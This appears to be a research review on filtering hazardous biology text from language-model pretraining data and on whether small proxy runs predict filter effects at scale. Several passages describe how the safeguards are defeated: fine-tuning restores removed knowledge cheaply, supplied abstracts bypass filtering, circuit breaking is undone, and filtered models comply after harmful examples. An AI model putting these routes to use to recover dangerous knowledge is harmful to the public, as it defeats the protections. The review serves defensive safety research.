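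### Large models learn from worse text

Lighter filtering can become the better choice at larger scale even when no text is repeated. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and compared four cut-offs, with enough text that no model needed a second pass. Keeping the top 3 per cent was best for runs below 10²¹ FLOP, and keeping the top 10 per cent was best around 10²². Extrapolating their fitted curves puts the best cut-off at 30 per cent beyond 10²³ FLOP, but their largest run used 6 × 10²¹.

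Mohri and colleagues tested the limits of this tolerance by adding deliberately bad text to their sample. In one version, they added more Common Crawl pages with the words within each page shuffled. The 15-million-parameter model did worse with any amount of shuffled text. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled text than without it, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as intact text. With eight times as much, it had not caught up with the model trained only on intact text after 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling.

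A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model trained on a shuffled page about France can learn that "Paris" and "capital" are connected. Adding strings of random letters, which carry no such information, mostly brought no benefit, though larger models handled them better than small ones did. Shuffled pages also brought no gain on the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the text is shuffled.

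Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of model size with a simple linear model. Suppose that the training data contains several independent patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and that the model has room for only *r* of them. The lowest loss it can reach is

noise + the sum of σ_j² over every pattern after the *r*-th.

A dataset might contain two patterns from good text, with strengths 5 and 3, and one from junk, with strength 4 (the numbers are invented). A model that can learn only two patterns learns the strongest two, so it misses the useful pattern of strength 3, which adds 3² = 9 to its loss. A model that can learn three patterns learns them all, and the junk does not increase its loss. Transformers are far more complicated, but the experiments are consistent with this example.

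The shuffled pages helped because they were added to a small supply of intact text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of shuffled documents in a plentiful supply of text. Models trained on cleaner mixtures mostly had a lower loss, even on test text with more shuffling, and this ranking changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Rankings of ordinary datasets may stay as stable across scales as they do in *DataDecide* partly because developers usually compare datasets that are large enough for the run.

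### Predicting where the curves cross

Mohri and colleagues also estimated when raw text would become the better choice for the full 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection. They compared raw text only with RefinedWeb, using samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. For each model size and sample, they measured how much training on raw text a model needed to beat the best loss that a model of that size could reach on RefinedWeb. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest sample, three over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over the largest. The largest sample, 15 times the size of the smallest, therefore required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model trained on the largest raw sample never beat the best RefinedWeb loss for its size.

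To extend this to 240 trillion tokens, they tried two rules for how model size grows with the data: 600 training tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek-V4, and four passes over the data. Under either rule, the crossing for each model size falls at one sample size, and therefore at one compute budget. For each rule, these points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and both lines reach 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

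The two rules describe very different runs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. By the rule of thumb for compute, a 10³⁰ FLOP run at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters and pass over the data about 40 times, while a run limited to four passes would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Both forecasts also extrapolate across roughly nine orders of magnitude in compute, from experiments whose largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. Some of the crossings they rely on are themselves projections, because the runs stopped too early. The full collection also holds less new text than its size suggests, because it contains many duplicate pages, whereas a small random sample contains few.

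Any forecast of a crossing is fragile when the two curves are nearly parallel. Suppose that the loss is 30 × *C*^(−0.050) on filtered text and 36 × *C*^(−0.054) on raw text, where *C* is compute. These invented curves cross at

*C* = (36/30)^(1/0.004) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

If the second exponent is 0.053 instead, they cross at about 2.5 × 10²⁶, so an error of 0.001 in one exponent moves the crossing from the scale of a small experiment to that of a frontier run.

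Other forecasts differ just as widely. Mizrahi and colleagues fit the best percentage of text to keep as 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25, where *C* is training compute in FLOP. This reaches 100 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. Their starting pool was cleaner than raw Common Crawl, and they warn that the formula may fail as it approaches 100 per cent. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted curves to more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 23 datasets, and the curves often crossed. These crossings are in projected losses, and the fitted coefficients and exponents rose and fell together so closely that small fitting errors could shift a crossing a long way.

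Shorter extrapolations can be accurate if the formula accounts for repeated text. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary power law fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters underestimated the loss of larger models when training text was repeated. A formula that included repetition and text quality predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 1 per cent.

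### Which of these effects apply to hazard filters

Repetition should matter much less for hazard filters, because they remove little text. If a model trains on as many tokens as the unfiltered corpus contains, it sees the text left by O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter only about 1.09 times, compared with 48 times for DCLM-Baseline. One exception is Rathi and Radford's most aggressive threshold, which removed half of all tokens and would force a developer who is short of text to repeat the rest. Another arises when a developer repeats the remaining biology text to make up for what the filter removed. In that case, the proxy run should repeat it as often as the target run will.

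Large models learn from poor text, so small proxy runs could underestimate how much an over-cautious filter harms performance in the retain domain. Such a filter has low precision and discards many harmless pages, some of them badly written or cluttered. A small model may lose nothing without those pages, while a large model could have learned from them.

On the forget domain, the ranking of filtered and unfiltered data is unlikely to reverse with scale, since the filter removes the text that teaches the subject. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute than the baseline's, so the gap widened. But the ranking of two hazard filters could reverse. Suppose that filter A catches every clear document on a dangerous subject but leaves fragments, such as badly scanned pages and stray sentences in forum threads, while filter B catches the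 fragments but misses a few clear documents. A small model learns mainly from clear documents, so A looks better. A larger model might piece together enough from the fragments to make B the better filter. This is consistent with the linear model, in which a subject that takes up less of the training text forms a weaker pattern, so a small model drops it first and a larger one has room for it.

The shuffled-word experiment only partly supports this conjecture. Shuffled pages made up most of the training text in some versions of the experiment, whereas leaked fragments would make up a tiny share. The measured gain was in average loss on ordinary text, which a model can lower by learning which words tend to appear together. A laboratory procedure depends on the order of its steps, and shuffling destroys that order. Experiments that deliberately let hazardous documents past a filter provide more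 direct evidence.

A developer can look for such a reversal by testing each filter at several model sizes and checking whether the best filter's advantage shrinks as the models grow. Wang and Kanamori had some success with this approach when choosing how often to repeat biomedical papers and court decisions. They measured seven options on models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extended each option's trend to 520 million, and kept the three that looked best. For both subjects, these three included the option that proved best at 520 million parameters, while the three best options at 80 million did not.

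## What hazard-filter runs at 7 billion parameters and below have compared

To see whether the ranking of hazard filters changes with scale, researchers have to train a model on the text each filter leaves, then repeat the comparison at another model size. Two studies have made this comparison, each reporting results at only one size. O'Brien and colleagues compared filters on 6.9-billion-parameter models for *Deep Ignorance*, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar comparison at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Both studies found that filtering reduces a model's knowledge of the forget domain, but neither found a clear ranking among its better filters.

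### The test that both studies used

Both studies measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology, reverse genetics and viral vectors. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on another way of controlling dangerous knowledge, WMDP's creators removed operationally sensitive information from it before release.

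A model can score well on WMDP-Bio without much knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, where chance is 25. They also gave three larger models the four answers without the question, and all three got the same 405 questions right. Dropping these left a "robust" set of 868 questions. They also used a cloze test, which doesn't show the model the options together. It takes the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrects for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This format suits 1,076 of the original questions.

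O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from scientific papers that come with WMDP, including the papers its questions are based on. They trained their classifier on the same papers, so their filters match the test unusually well. A filter built from other sources would be at a disadvantage on WMDP-Bio, even if it removed just as much dangerous text.

### Four filters on one size of model

The blocklist of 6,178 terms caught 98 per cent of the labelled test documents that contained biothreat proxy knowledge, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged contained any. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold of the second-stage classifier at 0.0105, so it removes any flagged document that it gives more than about a 1 per cent probability of containing proxy knowledge. Random samples of the removed text included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry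 on a cancelled basketball tournament. The researchers did not measure recall or precision on the training corpus, because that would have required labelling a very large number of documents.

The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of "annealing" data, half of it web text and the rest mainly scientific papers, instructions and Wikipedia. Each phase used either the blocklist alone or the blocklist and the classifier, giving four filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist in both phases. The weak filter differs only in the annealing phase, where it adds the classifier and replaces the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier approved.

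The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
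| Blocklist | Both stages (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

All four filters clearly work. The filtering gap is 6 to 9 points on the robust set and 10 to 12 on the cloze test, while MMLU scores fall by less than 2 points. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the weak filter had just left its model less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They further trained that model and the baseline on about 99,000 such questions, and both gained about 2 points on the robust set, so the gap stayed the same.

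The ranking of the filters is much less clear. The weak filter is the best of the four on the robust set and the worst on the cloze test. Only one of the six pairs of filters falls in the same order on both.

On the cloze test, the baseline scores well above chance, but every filtered model scores within 2 points of it. Because of this floor effect, the test cannot show which filter left less hazardous knowledge behind. On the robust set, the filters differ by up to 2.8 points, but with 868 questions, a score near 35 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of questions alone. Some of that error cancels out because every model answered the same questions, but variation between random seeds does not, and the comparison has only one model per filter.

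The general benchmarks show how large the unexplained variation can be. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, the score rose from 47 per cent without a filter to 54 per cent with the weak filter. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have improved last-word prediction that much. In another set of results, O'Brien and colleagues report 52 per cent for the unfiltered baseline.

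A wider range of filters would have made ranking easier. The researchers also trained and released a model with a much weaker filter, but they left it out of their comparison. That filter used a classifier threshold of 0.5 and removed only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removes. If the model had scored close to the others, most of the blocklist's removals would have been unnecessary.

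The baseline was also weak for its size. It answered 43 per cent of the robust questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for OLMo-2 7B and 65 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, open models of similar size that had much more training. These runs therefore do not show how the four filters would compare after longer training, even at 7 billion parameters.

### Fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt

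Anyone who can download a model can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered baseline, and the researchers call them "tamper-resistant" only in this sense. For comparison, they tested the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. That model returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous biology.

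An attacker who has the right text can overcome this resistance cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filter at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. When they fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on 80,000 of the classifier's highest-scoring documents, it learned less than it did from the same amount of WMDP's papers.

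Filtering also does little to stop a model from using text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but nearly as well as the baseline when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. They point out that a person with a search tool could often find the same passage without a model's help. Still, a low WMDP score doesn't show that a model with web search will be unable to use what it finds.

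The results may not extend to other kinds of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. Filtering made these models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it made them more likely to comply with harmful requests after seeing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything.

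### Anthropic's comparison of three filters

Chen and colleagues studied filters for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared classifiers without training any models on the filtered data. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless documents, and tested how well each classifier told them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of what counted as harmful, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. They used the small model to scan the pretraining corpus because using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much.

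Chen and colleagues then pretrained models on data from three filters: the fine-tuned classifier alone, that classifier with a list of dangerous names, and a two-step filter that combined the fine-tuned and prompted classifiers. To keep the amount of training data equal, they drew the filtered data from a larger pool of documents. The classifier worked about equally well with and without the list. The two-step filter failed: the model trained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, even though the prompted classifier had come first in the earlier test. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used to test the classifiers.

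With the filter they chose, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction relative to chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Scores on general benchmarks did not drop significantly. The effect is real but small, which makes it hard to compare filters. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Two filters would then have to differ by about 1.1 points, or nearly 40 per cent of the whole effect, to be told apart with reasonable confidence.

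They report these results only for "a medium model size" and do not give a parameter count. Readers therefore cannot tell how much smaller that model was than Anthropic's largest models, or whether the two-step filter would also have come last in a larger one.

### Tests of filter order at a second size

O'Brien and colleagues leave other model sizes to future work, so the evidence on whether filters rank the same across sizes comes from experiments that use harmless text as a stand-in for hazardous text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models at four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. At every size, undoing token filtering took more fine-tuning than undoing document filtering, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. This is some evidence that rankings transfer across sizes, but token filtering also harmed the models' biology performance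 more at every size, so it may just have been the stricter filter.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences rather than text. Their broadest filter reduced performance on viral proteins more than their narrowest did at every model size they trained with both. This order was almost certain in advance because the broadest filter removed everything the narrowest did and much more, but a developer choosing between two good classifiers has a harder comparison to make.

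### Two outcomes to trade off

Researchers usually rank ordinary datasets by a single number, such as average benchmark score. A hazard filter has two results, the filtering gap and the damage to the retain domain, and one filter is plainly better than another only if it wins on at least one and does not lose on the other. Otherwise the developer has to decide how much damage a larger gap is worth. A simple way to write this is

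net benefit = filtering gap − *w* × fall in MMLU,

where *w* is the number of points of filtering gap that the developer would give up to save one point of MMLU. Averaged over the two WMDP-Bio formats, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* has a gap of 9.8 points and costs 1.7 points of MMLU, while the weak filter has a gap of 9.3 and costs 0.1. The strong filter is then the better choice only if *w* is below about 0.3. On the cloze test alone, it is better for any *w* up to about 1.4. On the robust set alone, the weak filter wins on both counts and *w* makes no difference.

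A proxy run can also rank the filters correctly on each outcome and still lead to the wrong choice. As an invented example, suppose that *w* is 1 and that, in small models, filter A has a gap of 10 points and does 1 point of damage, while filter B has a gap of 8 and does no damage. A wins by 9 to 8. In the target model, A has a gap of 14 and does 5 points of damage, while B has a gap of 12 and does 1 point of damage, so B wins by 11 to 9. A still removes more knowledge and does more damage, but its lead in the gap has stayed at 2 points while its extra damage has grown from 1 point to 4. This could happen if large models learn more than small ones from the harmless pages that an over-cautious filter discards.

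Rathi and Radford, and Chen and colleagues, compared filters at equal damage, which avoids having to choose *w*. But this requires training several models per filter at different thresholds, and thresholds that do equal damage at one model size may not at another. Glarou and Jaggi chose a token-filtering rate of 15 per cent on their smallest model so that general loss would match that of a second method. At 1.03 billion parameters, they changed the settings of both methods to keep general performance comparable across sizes.

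### Rival filters leave almost the same text

Many of the datasets in *DataDecide* had little text in common, whereas two serious hazard filters make the same decision about nearly all text. The strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance* treat the first 500 billion tokens identically and make different decisions about 4.4 per cent of the annealing documents. If those documents are of average length, they make up about 0.4 per cent of all the training text, and much of their text is harmless.

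The share of the corpus on which two filters differ is even smaller. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a corpus is hazardous, and that one filter has a recall of 98 per cent and another 99 per cent. The extra hazardous text that the first filter lets through is one hundred-thousandth of the corpus. A compute-optimal proxy with 100 million parameters trains on about 2 billion tokens, so the difference is 20,000 tokens, or about 16 web pages of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, which no benchmark is likely to detect. At the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, the difference would be about 4,500 pages, which might be detectable, but its effect would still have to exceed the variation between random seeds.

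The failure of Anthropic's two-step filter showed that the classifier with the best score on labelled documents does not always make the best filter. It is therefore risky to rank filters only by their recall and precision on labelled documents, although this would be much cheaper than doing training runs.

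## The view that small runs understate a filter's effect

A developer who has chosen a filter still needs to estimate its effect in the target run, and a proxy run may underestimate it. In three studies that compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data at several sizes, the filtering gap widened as the models grew.

The clearest example comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who tested how well their protein models could predict the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made no statistically significant difference to predictions for viral proteins in models of 8, 35 and 150 million parameters, but it made those predictions clearly worse in models of 650 million and 3 billion. A developer who had tested the filter only on the smaller models would have concluded that it had no effect on this task.

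### What the studies removed

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At each size they compared an unfiltered baseline with a model trained without medical documents and two models trained with token filtering, one using loss masking and the other using token removal. They measured loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers on other subjects.

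In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models at seven sizes. They mainly studied a cheaper substitute for filtering that gives each sensitive subject its own small modules inside the network, which the developer can switch off for users who should not have that capability. They used filtered models as the baseline, and those models provide the evidence on scaling.

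About 99 per cent of their training text was web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. The rest came in equal parts from papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and from programs in Lisp, a less common programming language. In the scaling runs, the filter removed the cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp text and kept the virology papers. The runs therefore did not directly test the filtering of biology text, and a third of the forget-domain score comes from Lisp code.

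Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein. At each size, they left viral proteins out of one model's training data, and left out both viral proteins and proteins with similar sequences for another.

| | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 50 million to 5 billion | 8 million to 3 billion |
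| Training tokens | about 20 per parameter | about 20 per parameter | 315 billion at every size |
| Share of data removed | 18% of documents, for the document filter | about 0.75% of tokens | 0.9% or 4.8% of proteins |
| Basis for removal | classifier | source of the text | taxonomic label, with or without a similarity search |
| Increase in compute from smallest to largest | about 900 times | about 10,000 times | about 375 times |
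| Compute of largest run (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²¹ |

### How much the gap widened

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, both document and token filtering became more effective as compute grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one. In compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 30-fold slowdown means an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters would match the filtered one. That size is well within the range of the trained models. A 7,000-fold slowdown implies an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the series, so the estimate depends on extending the baseline's line below the measured points.

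Loss may also exaggerate the effect of token filtering. A model never trained to predict medical words will give them low probability even where the context makes them easy to guess. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss masking acts directly on the quantity they measure, so they also gave their largest models medical exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of these, which suggests they lacked medical knowledge as well as vocabulary. The evidence of a trend still comes from loss alone, because of the floor effect in their smaller models.

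Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the fraction of its own training that the baseline needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect, and 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of 2. On the removed domains, the ratio fell as the models grew. The effects were much smaller than Rathi and Radford's, at least in the smaller models. At 200 million parameters, the modular method and a similar one had ratios of 0.69 and 0.61, or slowdowns of only 1.4 and 1.6. Both methods closely tracked filtering at every size.

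The trend depends heavily on the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at those sizes, compared with three at smaller sizes. They also grouped the training text differently. To save memory, they added up the updates from several small batches before changing a model's parameters. Each group of batches mixed different kinds of text for the baseline, but held only one kind for the filtered models below 5 billion parameters.

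In a check at 200 million parameters, the second method alone lowered an unfiltered model's compute ratio on virology to 0.76. But for the modular method and its close relative, it changed the ratio on the removed domains by no more than 0.01, so it probably does not explain the widening gap. Roland and colleagues did not repeat the check at other sizes.

Maiwald and colleagues' results are the easiest to compare across model sizes. The table shows how much filtering raised the loss on viral proteins that the models had not trained on. The last column gives the change in the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins.

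| Parameters | Increase in loss without viral proteins | Further increase without similar proteins | Change in mutation correlation without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The experiment used one model for each combination of size and filter, so its significance tests measure variation between proteins, not how much a second training run would have differed. The non-viral proteins give a rough idea of the variation between runs, because filtering changed the loss on them by no more than 0.008 at any size. By that standard, chance differences between runs could explain the gap at 8 million parameters but not the gaps at 150 million and above.

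Among virus families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. At 650 million parameters, the gap was 0.070 for viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens and only 0.008 for influenza A, compared with 0.361 for other viruses that infect humans. The average gap over a broad forget domain can therefore widen with scale even if the filter has little effect on the most dangerous part of that domain.

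### Why the gap might widen

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, and it can learn this from text on other subjects. The filter therefore removes little of what a small model would have learned. A larger model has already learned most of the general patterns, so more of its improvement comes from facts and terms specific to the subject, which a filtered model cannot learn from the remaining text.

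This can be written as

loss on the forget domain = general part + domain part.

Filtering leaves the general part unchanged but prevents the domain part from falling. The numbers below are invented.

| | General part | Domain part, unfiltered | Domain part, filtered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy run | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Target run | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The gap is six times as large in the target run because the unfiltered model learned more about the subject. The filtered model also improved. Its total loss fell from 4.0 to 3.3, so it was more capable in the subject than it had been in the proxy run.

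Something similar happened in Maiwald and colleagues' models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' mutation correlation rose by 0.196 on viral proteins. The filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins, gained 0.071, or 36 per cent as much. On non-viral proteins, both groups gained about 0.23. Larger filtered models were therefore better at making predictions about viral proteins, even though they had never trained on any.

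Two other results support the explanation. Roland and colleagues took sentences from the removed domains and compared each token's loss in filtered and unfiltered models. In a sentence on nuclear physics, the extra loss fell on terms such as "fission" and "scission", while grammatical words were almost unaffected. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in their two largest models, filtering worsened predictions most for the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted best. The explanation implies this, since a filter can only take away what the model would otherwise have learned.

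Neither result measures how the balance between general and domain learning changes with size. Roland and colleagues chose their sentences to illustrate the effect. A much better test would be to repeat the token comparison on a large sample of text at each of their seven model sizes.

### Larger models or more training data

In compute-optimal experiments, the model and the dataset grow together, so either could be widening the gap between the filtered model and the baseline. Between Roland and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the baseline's training text on each removed subject grew from about 2.4 million to 250 million tokens. A baseline trained on 100 times as many nuclear physics papers should outperform a model trained on none by a wider margin, even if model size itself makes no difference.

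Maiwald and colleagues' design separates the effect of model capacity from that of the amount of domain text. Their unfiltered models all trained on the same viral proteins for the same number of steps, so the widening gap across sizes must come from the models. The 8-million-parameter model had about 39,000 training tokens per parameter and still gained almost nothing from viral proteins, probably because it lacked the capacity to learn much that was specific to them. The small models in the compute-optimal studies were short of both capacity and domain text.

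More training also widened the gap at a fixed model size. Maiwald and colleagues tested saved copies of their 650-million-parameter models on a separate set of viral proteins. For the broader filter, the gap was 0.058 after 25,000 steps and 0.147 after 150,000. In the last 50,000 steps, the unfiltered model's loss on these proteins fell by 0.037, while the filtered model's fell by 0.010. Their 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

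Developers often train their largest models well past 20 tokens per parameter. If text behaves like proteins, a compute-optimal proxy run understates the gap in such a target run, both because the proxy is smaller and because it trains on fewer tokens per parameter. A developer could check the effect of longer training by continuing to train a filtered and an unfiltered proxy past the compute-optimal point, which costs much less than training a larger pair.

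The proxy run also has to apply the filter during the same part of training as the target run. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40 per cent of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective. A proxy run filtered from the start would therefore overstate the filter's effect on a target run that began without it.

### Why the slowdown figures are not comparable

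The slowdowns of 7,000 and 1.5 come from different forget domains and different calculations. Rathi and Radford look for a smaller unfiltered model, trained to completion, that has the same loss as the filtered one. Roland and colleagues take an unfiltered model of the same size as the filtered one and look for the point in its training when it had that loss.

A compute-optimal model reaches a given loss with the least compute. A large model stopped early needs more, because it has too many parameters for the data it has seen. Suppose a filtered model trained with 10²¹ FLOP has the same loss as a small unfiltered model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP. An unfiltered model as large as the filtered one might reach that loss after 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Rathi and Radford's calculation would then give a slowdown of 100, while Roland and colleagues' would give 25 for the same filtered model.

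The learning rate schedule adds to the difference. Roland and colleagues keep the rate constant for most of the run and lower it over the last tenth, which usually brings a further drop in loss. The filtered model's final loss includes this drop, but most points on the baseline's curve come before it. The baseline therefore appears to need more training to reach the same loss, which makes the slowdown look smaller.

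The amount of forget-domain text probably matters too. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18 per cent of their corpus as medical, so the baseline had a lot of medical text to learn from. In Roland and colleagues' study, each specialist subject made up about 0.25 per cent of the training text. A hazardous subject is likely to be at least as rare, so a slowdown of thousands of times for medicine is a poor guide to the slowdown for a subject such as virus enhancement.

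The trends are easier to compare than the figures. Suppose that the unfiltered model's loss on the forget domain falls with compute as *C*^(−α) and the filtered model's as *C*^(−β). By Rathi and Radford's definition,

slowdown ∝ *C*^(1 − β/α).

If both losses fell at the same rate, the slowdown would be the same at every size. Rathi and Radford found that β was smaller than α, so the slowdown grew with size. If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten. They measured the exponents over a 900-fold range of compute, which doesn't show whether the same exponents hold far beyond that range.

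### How cleanly the filters worked

A widening gap is less surprising when the filter misses almost nothing. Roland and colleagues removed whole sources, such as the cybersecurity papers on arXiv, so they did not need a classifier to recognise the text, and almost nothing they meant to remove could leak through. Some of the web pages they kept probably discussed computer security or nuclear physics, but the specialist papers were gone. A developer filtering a web corpus has no source labels that identify the text to remove, and so would need a classifier.

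Rathi and Radford's filters are more realistic, and the gap widened despite the filters' mistakes. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. Their document filter left much more medical text in the data, because only 23 per cent of the documents in the corpus contained no medical tokens. Many pages it kept would have included a few sentences on medicine. This probably explains much of the difference between the 30-fold slowdown from document filtering and the 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering, but even the slowdown from document filtering grew with model size. Both groups also tested filters with deliberately poor or incomplete labels, and those filters were much less effective.

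The protein results show that related data can partly replace what a filter removes. Maiwald and colleagues' narrower filter left in about 1.9 million proteins whose sequences resembled viral ones. Removing these as well made almost no difference to the smallest model, but at 3 billion parameters it increased the gap between filtered and unfiltered models by half. The larger models had evidently learned something about viruses from the similar proteins. Even with the narrower filter, the gap still widened with model size, because the unfiltered models gained even more from the viral proteins.

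That result supports the case that small runs understate a filter's effect. If larger models make better use of related material, a developer who judges this material harmless from a small run may keep text that a large model can learn from. In this experiment, results from the 8- and 35-million-parameter models did not indicate that the choice between the two filters would matter.

### Performance outside the forget domain

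None of the three studies found that damage to the retain domain grew as fast as the filtering gap, which would have meant that larger models gained little from filtering. Roland and colleagues' filtered models kept nearly the same compute ratio on general text and virology at every size. In Maiwald and colleagues' models, the loss on non-viral proteins hardly changed, and at 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins slightly improved predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

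Virology is easy to preserve when the removed subjects are cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Rathi and Radford set a harder test by removing medicine and keeping biology. Their largest token-filtered models did slightly worse than the baseline on biology questions, but no worse on subjects further from medicine.

Rathi and Radford argue that large models should also handle strict filters better. A strict threshold removes nearly all of the forget domain but only part of the retain domain, and a large enough model may be able to learn the retain domain from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter thresholds came closer to the best available trade-off as model size increased. However, losing the harmless text that a strict filter discards may also hurt large models more, and these experiments do not show whether a small run overstates or understates this damage.

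### The cost of fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Another measure of a filter's effect is how much fine-tuning the filtered model needs to learn the missing subject, since a wider gap should take more fine-tuning to close. A larger filtered model has more to catch up on, but it also learns more from each batch of text.

In Maiwald and colleagues' models, the wider gap mattered more. The table shows how much compute models trained with the broader filter needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP.

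| Parameters | Fine-tuning compute (exaFLOP) |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

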